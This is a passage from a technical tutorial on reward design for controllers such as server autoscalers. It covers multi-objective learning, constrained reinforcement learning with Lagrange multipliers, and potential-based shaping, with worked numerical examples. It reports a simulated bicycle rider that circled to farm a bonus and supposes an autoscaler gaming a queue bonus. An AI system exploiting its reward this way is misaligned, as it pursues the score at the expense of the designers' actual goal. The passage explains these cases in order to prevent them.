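This matters only if the operator wants such a solution. With a refund of $0.02 for every late request, w is 20 and five servers are cheapest. An operator who pays for each late request gains nothing from a 4% allowance. The weighted sum gives the wrong answer when the operator pays nothing for up to 4% late requests and a heavy penalty beyond that, because a fixed price per late request can't represent those terms.

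### How a learner keeps objectives apart

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) covers methods that replace the single reward with a list of numbers, one for each objective. One way to learn from such a list is to store several possible outcomes for each state and discard only those that are worse than another on every objective.

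In an invented two-day example, a depot must decide whether to order overtime tonight. With overtime, tonight costs 3 and no parcels are late. The learner has already found two possible continuations from tomorrow's state, one with a cost of 2 and one late parcel, the other with a cost of 5 and no late parcels. Adding tonight's figures gives totals of (5, 1) and (8, 0), with cost first. Without overtime, tonight has no cost and no late parcels, but the backlog makes tomorrow harder. The continuations, and therefore the totals, are then (4, 3) and (9, 1).

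The learner compares all four totals and drops (9, 1), because (5, 1) costs less and has the same number of late parcels. It keeps (4, 3), (5, 1) and (8, 0), records which action leads to each, and then repeats the calculation for earlier states. At the end, the starting state has a list of outcomes and a policy for reaching each. With a single weight, the learner would have kept only one total at every stage.

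These lists can grow quickly over a long horizon. Training an ordinary controller several times with different weights takes less computation. The engineer first trains at two extreme weights, then at the weight where those two policies earn the same weighted reward. In the server example that weight is 10. If the small machine cost only 0.5, training at 10 would find it, and the engineer would next try the weights where it ties with four servers and with five. The search stops when no new policy appears. But it finds only corners of the hull, so it would still miss the small machine at its original price.

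A simulator makes repeated training less of a burden. Shahab Samani and Stadler report that one training step takes seconds to minutes on the real system but milliseconds in simulation, and that training needs thousands of steps. They learn one model of the system and use it to train controllers for different goals in parallel. An operator could get a set of policies to choose from this way, with a single reward in each run. Mampage and colleagues' results also look like the two extremes of such a set. Their controller either reduced latency by up to 23% and failures by up to 34%, or saved up to 45% of infrastructure cost.

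Once the menu of policies exists, Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system selects the policy that best fits the current preferences, runs it, and has an overseer review the outcome. If server prices rise, the operator can switch to another stored policy without new training. After an incident, an engineer can look up how the alternatives would have performed on each objective. The people responsible for the service also choose the trade-off, instead of the engineer who wrote the reward. Vamplew and colleagues consider this essential because engineers often don't bear the consequences of the trade-off.

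The operator can avoid choosing from a menu by ranking the objectives in strict order. If punctuality comes first, the controller picks the least late policy and considers cost only to break ties. In the table, that policy is five servers, which any weight above 10 would also select. When lateness can take any value, no finite weight is equivalent to strict ranking, because a weighted controller rejects a tiny improvement that costs too much, while a strictly ranked one accepts it at any cost. Few operators want that, so a more useful version treats every policy with at most 4% late as equally good and picks the cheapest, which among the three fixed policies is the small machine.

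### Contracts that pay by the month

After choosing the objectives, a designer still has to decide whether to apply the contract before or after averaging the monthly results. Suppose the contract charges $1,000 for every month in which more than 4% of requests are late. With a steady controller, 3.5% of requests are late every month. With an uneven one, 1% are late in nine months out of ten and 26% in the tenth, which also averages 3.5%.

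If the designer averages the lateness first and then applies the contract, both controllers appear to cost nothing. If the designer applies the contract to each month and then averages the payments, the steady controller still costs nothing, but the uneven one costs $100 a month. Researchers call the first calculation the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return. The two agree when the contract sets a flat refund per late request, because the total refund is then proportional to the number of late requests, but they differ when the contract contains a threshold.

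Uneven service can also cost less, so the contract can reward a controller for concentrating its lateness in one month. A controller that is 6% late every month pays $1,000 a month. Another that is 3% late in nine months and 33% late in the tenth has the same average lateness but pays an average of only $100 a month.

A single reward can represent this contract, as Silver and colleagues would expect. The controller receives −1,000 at the end of a bad month and pays for servers as it goes. But it must observe how many requests have been late so far that month, because an extra server is worth more when the allowance is nearly used up. It must also plan far ahead, because at one decision every 15 seconds, a 30-day month contains 172,800 decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a $1,000 penalty about four hours away counts as roughly four cents. Once lateness is certain to exceed 4% for the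 month, the penalty also no longer gives the controller a reason to serve the remaining customers on time.

A promise about the long-run average is harder to write as a reward. Whether a month at 6% breaks the promise depends on all the other months, so a penalty based on that month alone can't express it. Designers can instead state the promise as a limit, and some methods then adjust the reward weight during training until the controller meets that limit.

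### Weights chosen by trial and error

When no contract sets a price, designers usually choose the weights by experiment. *Learning to Remember* says its weights came from "iterative empirical tuning", guided by the priority given to response time. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

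Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people do it. The participants came from four US research universities, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train a simulated animal on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to keep the animal from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

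A reward of 1 when the animal isn't hungry and 0 otherwise captures the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added other rewards. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each final submission and found that 53% failed to encode the task. Most of these worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

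One participant set the reward at 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1.0 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, because an animal that stays at the water collects 0.3 at nearly every step without the long walk to the food. The values do look reasonable as a ranking of situations. In their comments, 83% of participants judged how good each situation was in itself, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Ayimba and colleagues' utilisation reward has a similar weakness.

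Tuning can also tie a reward to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had abandoned an earlier version that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards on the same task with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. An engineer who tunes weights by watching results may therefore have to start again after changing the discount factor. A contract price would stay the same, but these results also suggest that a correct reward can train badly under some settings.

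The study covers one toy task with a single known goal, and its participants assigned values to situations instead of trading cost against service. It is good evidence that capable people make serious mistakes when they design rewards by feel, but it doesn't measure how often the weights in a working autoscaler are wrong.

### Changing the weights after training

*Learning to Remember* recalculated the scores of finished runs using different weights. The controllers' ranking stayed the same in all 12 cases that changed one weight by 50% and in all 81 combinations that varied all four weights together. The proposed controller's smallest lead over the next best was 0.067.

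For a recorded run, the mean reward is the sum of each term's mean multiplied by its weight, so the lead over any rival changes linearly with each weight. If the lead is positive at the extreme combinations of weights, it is also positive at every combination between them. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that the published ranking doesn't depend on choosing a weight of 0.55 over 0.50.

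Such a check can miss a large change in behaviour, though, if the controller isn't retrained. Suppose an engineer trains the server controller with w = 12, so that it always runs five servers. No requests were late in the recorded run, so the weight multiplies zero and the run still scores −5 when w is changed by 50%, to 6 or 18. The reward seems insensitive to w, but a controller retrained with w = 6 would always run four servers, and 10% of requests would be late.

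Re-scoring would have revealed the problem if the engineer had also kept a run with four servers. At w = 6 that run scores −4.6, higher than the other run. The method can detect a flip only between recorded policies, so it works better with a varied collection of runs than with a few controllers tuned for the same weights.

Designers can also rule out bad weights before training by re-scoring saved runs. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of AI systems that search for information to answer questions, added a bonus for finding useful material to the score for the answer. It used 3,840 saved runs to check how often different bonus weights would reverse the order of two attempts at the same question. The chosen weight of 0.25 is small enough that a perfect answer always outranks a completely wrong one. That guarantee holds whatever the controller learns later, but the counts may change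 as training produces new behaviour. To learn how an autoscaler responds to its weights, an engineer has to train it at several of them and compare the resulting cost and lateness.

### Flawed measures on the frontier

Keeping objectives apart removes the need to guess a weight, but it does not correct the measures. In the depot from the previous section, with its three orders and one crew, a multi-objective learner scores the plans separately on late orders and overtime. Abandoning order A gives one late order and no overtime. Finishing A after the other two gives one late order and three hours of overtime. The second plan is worse on overtime and no better on late orders, so the learner discards it, and the manager never sees the plan that delivers all three orders.

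*Learning to Remember* compared its learned controller with rivals including KEDA, a rule-based autoscaler. KEDA averaged about 47 replicas on each of the two test clusters, compared with about 12 for the learned controller. In about 5% of one-minute intervals, more than one in ten of KEDA's requests took longer than the 50-millisecond limit, and on one cluster this continued for 24 minutes in a row. Its average response time stayed within the limit in every interval, so a chart of average response time against fleet size would make KEDA look expensive but perfectly reliable.

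The efficiency score has a different problem because it depends on a target that the controller sets for itself. In most steps the trained controller selected 30%, the lowest target available, and processor use averaged about 16%. At 16%, the formula still gives a score of about 0.92 out of 1. The low target may well have helped response times, since it left spare capacity for sudden demand, but a score of 0.92 would mislead a manager about how busy the machines were.

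Adding another objective can fix a menu of this kind. If the depot also counts the days each order stays open, finishing A scores better on that objective than abandoning it, so the learner keeps the plan that finishes A. Vamplew and colleagues' review cycle allows objectives to be added after an incident, though this changes the system itself and not just the choice of policy.

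## Turning one goal into a constraint

In the server example, no fixed weight singled out a policy under which exactly 4% of requests are late, the most the contract allows. With a constraint, the 4% limit is set directly, and the controller looks for the policy with the lowest bill among those that meet it.

### Limits in place of exchange rates

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements, and its main argument also applies to service targets. A safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which improvement doesn't make the system usefully safer. A limit marks that point, and methods that keep several objectives separate have no standard equivalent. In the server example, reducing lateness from 10% to 4% saves the contract. Reducing it from 4% to 0% costs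 another 0.4 per period and gains the operator nothing, yet a weighted reward rises by the same amount for each percentage point in both ranges.

Ray and colleagues raise two other objections to fixed weights. A designer can't tell before training which weight will produce the required level of safety. And a weight that produces a safe final policy doesn't keep the controller safe during training, which matters if the controller learns on a live system.

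The saturation argument doesn't apply to an operator who refunds every late request, for whom a price remains the better description.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compared constraints with hand-set weights in a video game. A character had to reach a goal while following up to three rules: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each rule, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a controller for every combination. With only the marker rule, all seven controllers complied and many also did the main task well. With two rules, only 2 of 49 controllers complied and did the main task well, and with three rules, none of the 343 did.

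Their alternative gives each rule an indicator, which is 1 in any step where the event the rule covers happens and 0 otherwise. The average of an indicator is the share of steps in which the event happens, so the designer can set a threshold such as 90% or 99% without knowing the scale of the reward. A service-level objective already has this form, since each request is either late or not.

The constrained controllers succeeded with each of five rules on its own. When all five applied at once, the basic method learned to obey them but failed entirely at the main task. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth constraint, that the character must reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and using its penalty weight to strengthen the main reward. Constraints therefore replaced the search over weights, but handling all five rules together required this addition. The grid of seven values was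 coarse, so weights between the tested ones might have done better.

### The constrained problem as a linear programme

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with additional quantities to limit. Researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for the framework. In the version that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, use for their collection of test tasks, each limited quantity i has a function c_i(s,a), which scores every action in every state, and a threshold d_i. The problem is to

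maximise J_r(π) subject to J_{c_i}(π) ≤ d_i for every i,

where J_f(π) is the expected discounted total of f under policy π. A policy that meets every limit is feasible. Papers in this field call each c_i a "cost", even when the operator's actual bill is part of the reward r, as it is in the server example. There r is minus the bill and the only limited quantity is lateness.

With a finite number of states and actions, the problem becomes a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation that computers solve exactly. The unknowns are visit frequencies, written ρ(s,a), which are the visit counts from the hacking theorem rescaled so that they add up to 1. With a single limit d, now measured per step, the programme is

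maximise Σ r(s,a) ρ(s,a)

subject to Σ c(s,a) ρ(s,a) ≤ d,

Σ_a ρ(s′,a) = (1−γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) ρ(s,a) for every state s′,

and ρ(s,a) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The equation in the third line makes the time spent in each state match the rate at which the controller arrives there. Once a computer has found the best frequencies, the policy's probability of taking action a in state s is ρ(s,a) divided by the sum of ρ over all actions in s.

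The server example has one state, so the programme has one variable, the share x of periods with four servers. The bill is 4x + 5(1−x) = 5 − x, and 10x per cent of requests are late. With at most 4 per cent late, the lowest bill is 4.6, at x = 0.4. This is the mixture from the first table.

The best policy here has to choose at random. Roy and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a constrained one may not. The linear programme also shows how much randomness is necessary. At least one optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of non-zero frequencies is at most the number of balance equations plus the number of limits. Each visited state needs at least one non-zero frequency, so with a single limit, at most one state needs a random choice between two actions.

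Few operators can solve their problem this way. The Kubernetes autoscaler described earlier reads six measurements and has five actions. Dividing each measurement into ten levels gives a million states and five million unknowns, and the programme also requires the probability of every transition. Most operators therefore need a method that learns from experience.

### The multiplier as the price of slack

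The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty and lets the training procedure set its size. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc.

A feasible policy, one that keeps to the limit, has J_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so for any λ ≥ 0 its Lagrangian is at least as high as its return. The highest Lagrangian over all policies is therefore at least the best return that a feasible policy can earn. Every multiplier gives an upper bound on that return, and the dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound. In the server example, the scores are as follows.

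| Multiplier | Always four servers | Always five servers | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.3 | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| 10 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 20 | −5.2 | −4.2 | −4.2 |

The lowest bound is −4.6, at λ = 10, and it equals the return of the best mixture.

This multiplier measures how fast the bill falls as the limit is loosened. If the contract allowed 5% of requests to be late instead of 4%, the controller could run four servers in half of all periods, and the bill would fall from 4.6 to 4.5. That drop of 0.1 is the multiplier times 0.01. With servers at $1 and 1,000 requests per period, the operator is paying one cent for each late request it avoids. A manager who thinks a late request does more than a cent's worth of damage should negotiate or set a stricter limit. The manager can set the limit without naming a price in advance, then use the multiplier to calculate the price it implies.

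To find the multiplier, the training procedure changes it in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c(π) − d), so the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. Each change is proportional to the violation or the slack. The floor at zero prevents the controller from earning a reward for being late. In the server example with η = 30 and λ starting at 0, the controller runs four servers and exceeds the limit by 0.06, so λ rises by 1.8 per update. After six updates it is 10.8, and five servers become the better choice.

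### What the right multiplier leaves open

In the table, the lowest upper bound equalled the best feasible return, but in optimisation problems generally it can be higher, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that constrained reinforcement learning has no such gap if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with some margin.

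The result isn't obvious, because return is not a concave function of the action probabilities, and such problems often have a duality gap. The proof uses visit frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose visit frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, so its return and lateness are the same weighted average of theirs. This makes the best return a concave function of the limit on lateness, and a standard theorem then shows that the gap is zero.

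The proof only works if policies can randomise. If the operator must pick one fleet and keep it, the best choice is the small machine from the previous section. Its bill is 4.7, so its value is −4.7, but the lowest upper bound is still −4.6, which leaves a gap of 0.1.

Neural networks introduce another error because they can only approximate the ideal policy. Paternain and colleagues showed that if the network's action probabilities are off by at most ε in every state, the visit frequencies are off by at most ε/(1−γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 0.001 in each state can grow to 0.1. A large enough network can make the loss as small as desired, but training may not find that network.

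The requirement of room to spare, known as Slater's condition, also matters in practice. Five servers satisfy it in the example, with 0% late against a limit of 4%. If the contract allowed no late requests at all, five servers would meet the limit exactly and no policy could beat it. Any multiplier of 10 or more would then favour the right policy, but the update could never lower the multiplier, since lateness can't be negative. Occasional late requests caused by network faults would therefore raise it permanently.

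Even with no gap and the correct multiplier, the learner may not have a usable policy. At λ = 10 the penalised reward, like the weighted reward at w = 10, gives no reason to prefer the mixture with 4% late. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a monitoring task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A robot moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between its two available moves with equal probability is optimal. But if every location earns a reward of 1, all policies score the same, including one that reaches the first site and never leaves. They conclude that no fixed combination of the rewards can ensure that the robot learns the task.

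They also proved that if the controller keeps running while the multiplier keeps changing, and always uses a best policy for the current multiplier, its long-run behaviour meets the limits. Its return then falls short of the best possible by an amount at most proportional to the step size. In the server example with η = 30, the multiplier eventually repeats a cycle of five updates, two with four servers and three with five. Averaged over the cycle, lateness is exactly 4% and the bill is 4.6. But an engineer who stops the updates at any point gets either "always four" or "always five".

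Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore treat the multiplier as part of the state. They train one policy that takes both the system's condition and the current multiplier as inputs, and they keep updating the multiplier after deployment. The server controller would then order more capacity after a bad period and less after a good one. The operator must accept a controller whose behaviour never settles, and changing the fleet size must be cheap.

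### How the main algorithms work

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) subtracts the multiplier times the limited quantity from the reward at every step. While the multiplier is fixed, any standard algorithm can train on this penalised reward. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) uses the same penalised reward, but updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy and the network that predicts the policy's future reward. This gives the policy time to adapt to each penalty before it changes.

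A closely related method adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that restricts how much the policy can change in one update. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library, describes a version that works roughly as follows:

1. Run the current policy, recording the reward and the limited quantity.
2. Train two networks, called critics, to predict the future total of each.
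3. Use them to estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected on both measures, and subtract λ times the second estimate from the first.
4. Make actions with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%.
5. Compare the recorded total with the limit and update the multiplier.

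OmniSafe warns that the method is sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. If either is too large, the controller may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break the limit. The designer no longer chooses a weight but must still tune these two settings. They are easier to judge than a weight because the designer can compare the recorded lateness with the limit after every run.

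Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to respect the limit at every update instead of only at the end. Each update considers only a trust region, which is the set of policies close enough to the current one that recent data still predict their results. CPO looks for the policy with the highest return among those in the region that meet the limit, and calculates a new penalty each time. Suppose the server controller runs four servers in 30% of periods and the trust region lets this share move by 20 percentage points. If saving money were the only goal, the share would rise to 50%, but CPO stops at 40%, where lateness reaches the limit.

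CPO can't solve this smaller problem exactly for a neural network. Ji and colleagues explain that it relies on simplified local formulas and on inverting a very large matrix, and that these approximations sometimes produce unsuitable updates. The effect is clear in Ray and colleagues' tests, in which simulated robots moved to targets, pressed buttons or pushed boxes while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The table shows averages over 18 tasks, scaled so that unconstrained PPO equals 1. TRPO is an older algorithm that also uses a trust region.

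| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

CPO earned more reward than the multiplier methods largely because it exceeded the limit. The violations contradicted the results in the original CPO paper, and Ray and colleagues suspect this is because their own tasks were harder. They tuned each method by hand and trained it three times per task, and they caution that the figures don't show the best each algorithm could do.

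Part of the drop in return is justified, since the unconstrained robots earned their scores by taking unsafe actions. But on the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier had a return of 0.0 and almost no excess, so it stayed within the limit without accomplishing the task. An autoscaler can similarly stay within its limit by running every available server. An engineer should therefore compare a compliant controller's bill with that of the full fleet before calling the training a success.

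### Limits that are impossible, loose or in conflict

The multiplier update works only if a large enough penalty can make the controller meet the limit. Suppose demand grows until six servers leave 6.1% of requests late and ten leave 6.0%, because a slow database now causes nearly all the delay. If the limit is 4%, neither number of servers meets it, so the multiplier keeps rising at every update. The four extra servers reduce late requests by only a tenth of a percentage point, so they are worth running only when the multiplier is at least 4,000. With a step size of 30, it reaches that value after about 6,300 updates. From then on, the controller runs ten servers regardless of their cost.

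Roy and colleagues demonstrated a more severe version of this problem. They required a character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced this with an achievable rule after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the multipliers so that these and the weight on the main reward always added up to 1. But if a limit remains impossible, its multiplier approaches 1 and the weight on the main reward approaches 0, so the bill still has almost no influence on the controller. In many systems, an engineer can find an impossible limit before training by running the system at full capacity and measuring the lateness.

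A loose limit has the opposite effect. If the contract allowed a 12% late rate, four servers would be enough to meet it, the multiplier would fall to zero, and the controller would behave as though it had no service target. With an 8% limit, it would run four servers in 80% of periods. The formulation does not reward service better than the limit, so the operator must be willing to accept service at exactly the limit it sets.

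Limits can also be achievable separately but not together. The server operator might add a budget of 4.5 per period to the 4% limit on late requests. Keeping to the budget requires running four servers in at least half of all periods, which makes 5% of requests late, while keeping to the 4% limit costs 4.6 per period. With a multiplier on each limit, the two penalties push the controller in opposite directions, and at least one keeps growing. Solving the linear programme would show that no solution exists, but a learning algorithm only produces a controller that breaks one limit or both. Learning can also stall when a good policy exists, as it did with Roy and colleagues' five rules, which were compatible.

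### Discounted limits and monthly contracts

Most algorithms discount the limited quantity as they do the reward, whereas under a contract every late request counts equally. Take an hour of 240 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. A controller that runs five servers for the first half-hour and four for the second makes 5% of requests late, all in the second half-hour. That half-hour has only 23% of the weight in the discounted average, so the discounted lateness is 2.3% and the controller appears to meet a 4% limit that it breaks. Discounting doesn't particularly favor this schedule in the server example, because it shrinks the later savings too. It may favor a similar schedule in a depot, where refusing overtime tonight pushes the late parcels into shifts that count for less.

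One remedy is to update the multiplier with an undiscounted average, as Roy and colleagues do. They keep discounting only in the critics, which need it for stability. Sun and colleagues instead tighten the discounted limit so that meeting it guarantees meeting the undiscounted one. They want to keep the expected number of violating steps in a run below δ, which also keeps the probability of any violation below δ, because a run with a violation contains at least one violating step. To do this, they limit the discounted count to δ(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. For their runs of 2,250 steps, the argument works only if γ is at least about 0.9974. At that value the discounted limit is 385 times smaller than δ, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the result is over-conservative.

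### Learned and fixed multipliers in a power plant

Sun and colleagues applied their method to a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt. The controller sets the plant's power output and receives a higher reward the closer that output is to the demand from the grid. Rapid changes in output strain the equipment, so the constraints limit wear by keeping two temperatures in the secondary cooling circuit within bounds that vary over time.

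Each temperature bound has its own multiplier, which starts at zero. Unlike the standard update, the paper's update only raises multipliers, to avoid oscillation during training. A multiplier that overshoots therefore stays too high. The paper compares the resulting controller with PPO controllers trained at five fixed multipliers, testing each on 30 runs. The score measures closeness to demand, minus a deduction for each violation.

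| Multiplier | Score | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | −251.8 | 0.15% |
| Fixed at 0.1 | −1,600.3 | 36.98% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | −746.0 | 9.23% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | −261.9 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | −258.4 | 0.33% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | −273.0 | 0.49% |

The learned multipliers did best on both measures, but a fixed multiplier of 0.4 came close, and Sun and colleagues note that the larger fixed values happened to be near the learned ones. The controller trained at 0.5 spent more time in violation than the one trained at 0.4. With perfect training, a higher penalty shouldn't lead to more violations, so differences of this size may be due to chance. Sun and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, with no spread across repeated training runs. Their results support learning the multiplier to avoid searching for a fixed weight, since a controller trained with the wrong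 one can break the limits a third of the time, but they are weak evidence that learning the multiplier beats a well-chosen fixed weight.

All of these figures come from a simplified model, because one run of the full simulator takes days. When Sun and colleagues moved a retrained controller to the full simulator, it followed demand until one temperature came close to its bound, then began to oscillate and disturbed other parts of the plant. This happened even though they had capped how much the output could change per step. They suspect that the simplified model, built from smooth demand curves, didn't capture how sharply the reactor reacts to sudden commands. A multiplier trained on an inaccurate model may therefore fail to enforce the limit in the full simulator.

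### Averages and individual runs

A standard CMDP limits an expected total, so a controller can comply on average and still exceed the limit in a particular run. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) studies a simulated mobile network in which every run must stay within two kinds of budget. Each base station has an energy budget, and each user has a budget of handovers, which are switches from one station to another. The budgets are linked because a handover takes place only if a user requests a new station and that station agrees to serve the user.

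One study compared multipliers that change after each training episode with penalties that change at every time step within an episode. Controllers trained with the penalties nearly reached their final performance after one training episode, but under tight budgets they could start saving too late. Adjusting the scale of the penalties removed much of the difference between the two methods. The multipliers paced spending well without that adjustment but needed more training.

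Neither kind of penalty guarantees that a run stays within its budgets, so when the trained controller is in use, Jeong and colleagues also block any action that would exceed a budget. An autoscaler could enforce a spending cap the same way, by not starting a server that would exceed the cap. Blocking actions can't guarantee a lateness limit, because lateness also depends on how many customers arrive.

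## Guiding the learner with extra reward terms

A multiplier sets the size of the penalty for a late request, but it doesn't help the controller identify which decision made the request late. Suppose an autoscaler removes a server, traffic rises two minutes later, and requests start to miss their target a minute after that. If the controller acts every 15 seconds, the penalty arrives right after the last of a dozen decisions made since the removal. A learning algorithm can trace the penalty back to its cause, but only after seeing many similar cases. Reward shaping adds terms that give earlier feedback, such as a small penalty as soon as the queue starts to grow.

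Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the same difficulty. A simulated rider turns the handlebars several times, falls over and receives a penalty, but it is hard to tell which turn caused the fall and which ones helped. The rider learned only from these penalties and fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds, which Randløv attributes partly to the sparse feedback. Falls do no harm in a simulator, but a depot could not tolerate 500 bad nights while its controller learned.

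### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted the rider to reach a goal as well as balance. In their first experiments they gave it a bonus for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the result in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned the bonus for about half of each lap, while heading towards the goal, and received no penalty for the rest, so every lap raised the score.

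An autoscaler could learn to exploit its reward in the same way. If the reward includes a bonus whenever the queue gets shorter but no penalty when it gets longer, the autoscaler can earn more reward by letting requests pile up and then clearing them than by keeping the queue short.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a shaping term needs to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how good the state is. When the controller moves from s to s′, the shaping term is

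F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The controller trains on r + F instead of the base reward r. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies under r + F are exactly the best policies under r.

We can see why by adding up the shaping terms over T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^{T−1}[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of every state in between is added when the controller arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. If the system runs indefinitely and the potentials are bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The controller can't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

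In an invented example, a queue's potential is the negative of its length, and γ is 0.9. The queue grows from 10 requests to 30 and then falls back to 10.

| Queue length | Shaping term | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 → 30 | 0.9 × (−30) + 10 = −17 | −17 |
| 30 → 20 | 0.9 × (−20) + 30 = 12 | 10.8 |
| 20 → 10 | 0.9 × (−10) + 20 = 11 | 8.91 |
| Total | | 2.71 |

Holding the queue at 10 earns 1 in each step, which also totals 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so letting the queue fill and then clearing it gains nothing. If the bonus instead equaled any fall in the queue and ignored any rise, the same loop would earn 17.1 and the steady queue would earn nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement by noting that single steps of a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, although no policy can raise its total by looping.

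The original proof, which Klassen sets out in full, also covers systems where chance affects the next state. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. The result is the Bellman equation for the reward r + F, with Q(s,a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s,a). Within a state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. The same shift applies to the value of any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. The shaped reward ranks all policies as the base reward does, which makes it one of the few proxies that pass Skalse and colleagues' test for unhackability.

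Conversely, Ng and colleagues also proved that a transition-dependent shaping term can preserve the best policies in every possible system only if it has the potential form. Another kind of bonus may do no harm in a particular system, but the designer has to check.

The theorem holds for any potential, so in theory the choice affects only the speed of learning. The ideal potential of a state would be the return of the best policy from that state, because the learner would then have nothing left to learn beyond the next step. That return is unknown before training, but a rough estimate may be enough. For a grid where the robot receives a reward of −1 per step and its moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a depot, the potential might be minus the cost of clearing the current backlog. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a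 study of walking robots, cites earlier work in which potential-based terms sped up learning, but adds that the gain depended strongly on the quality of the reference movements they were based on.

### Where the guarantee breaks

Training usually runs in episodes of limited length, so the potential of the final state doesn't vanish. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses episodes of up to 324 steps, where the leftover is at most γ^324 times the largest potential, or about 4% at a discount factor γ of 0.99. For an hour-long episode of 240 steps, it would be 9%. For an episode of 15 steps, it would be 86%, which is enough for a controller to sacrifice real reward to finish in a state with a high potential.

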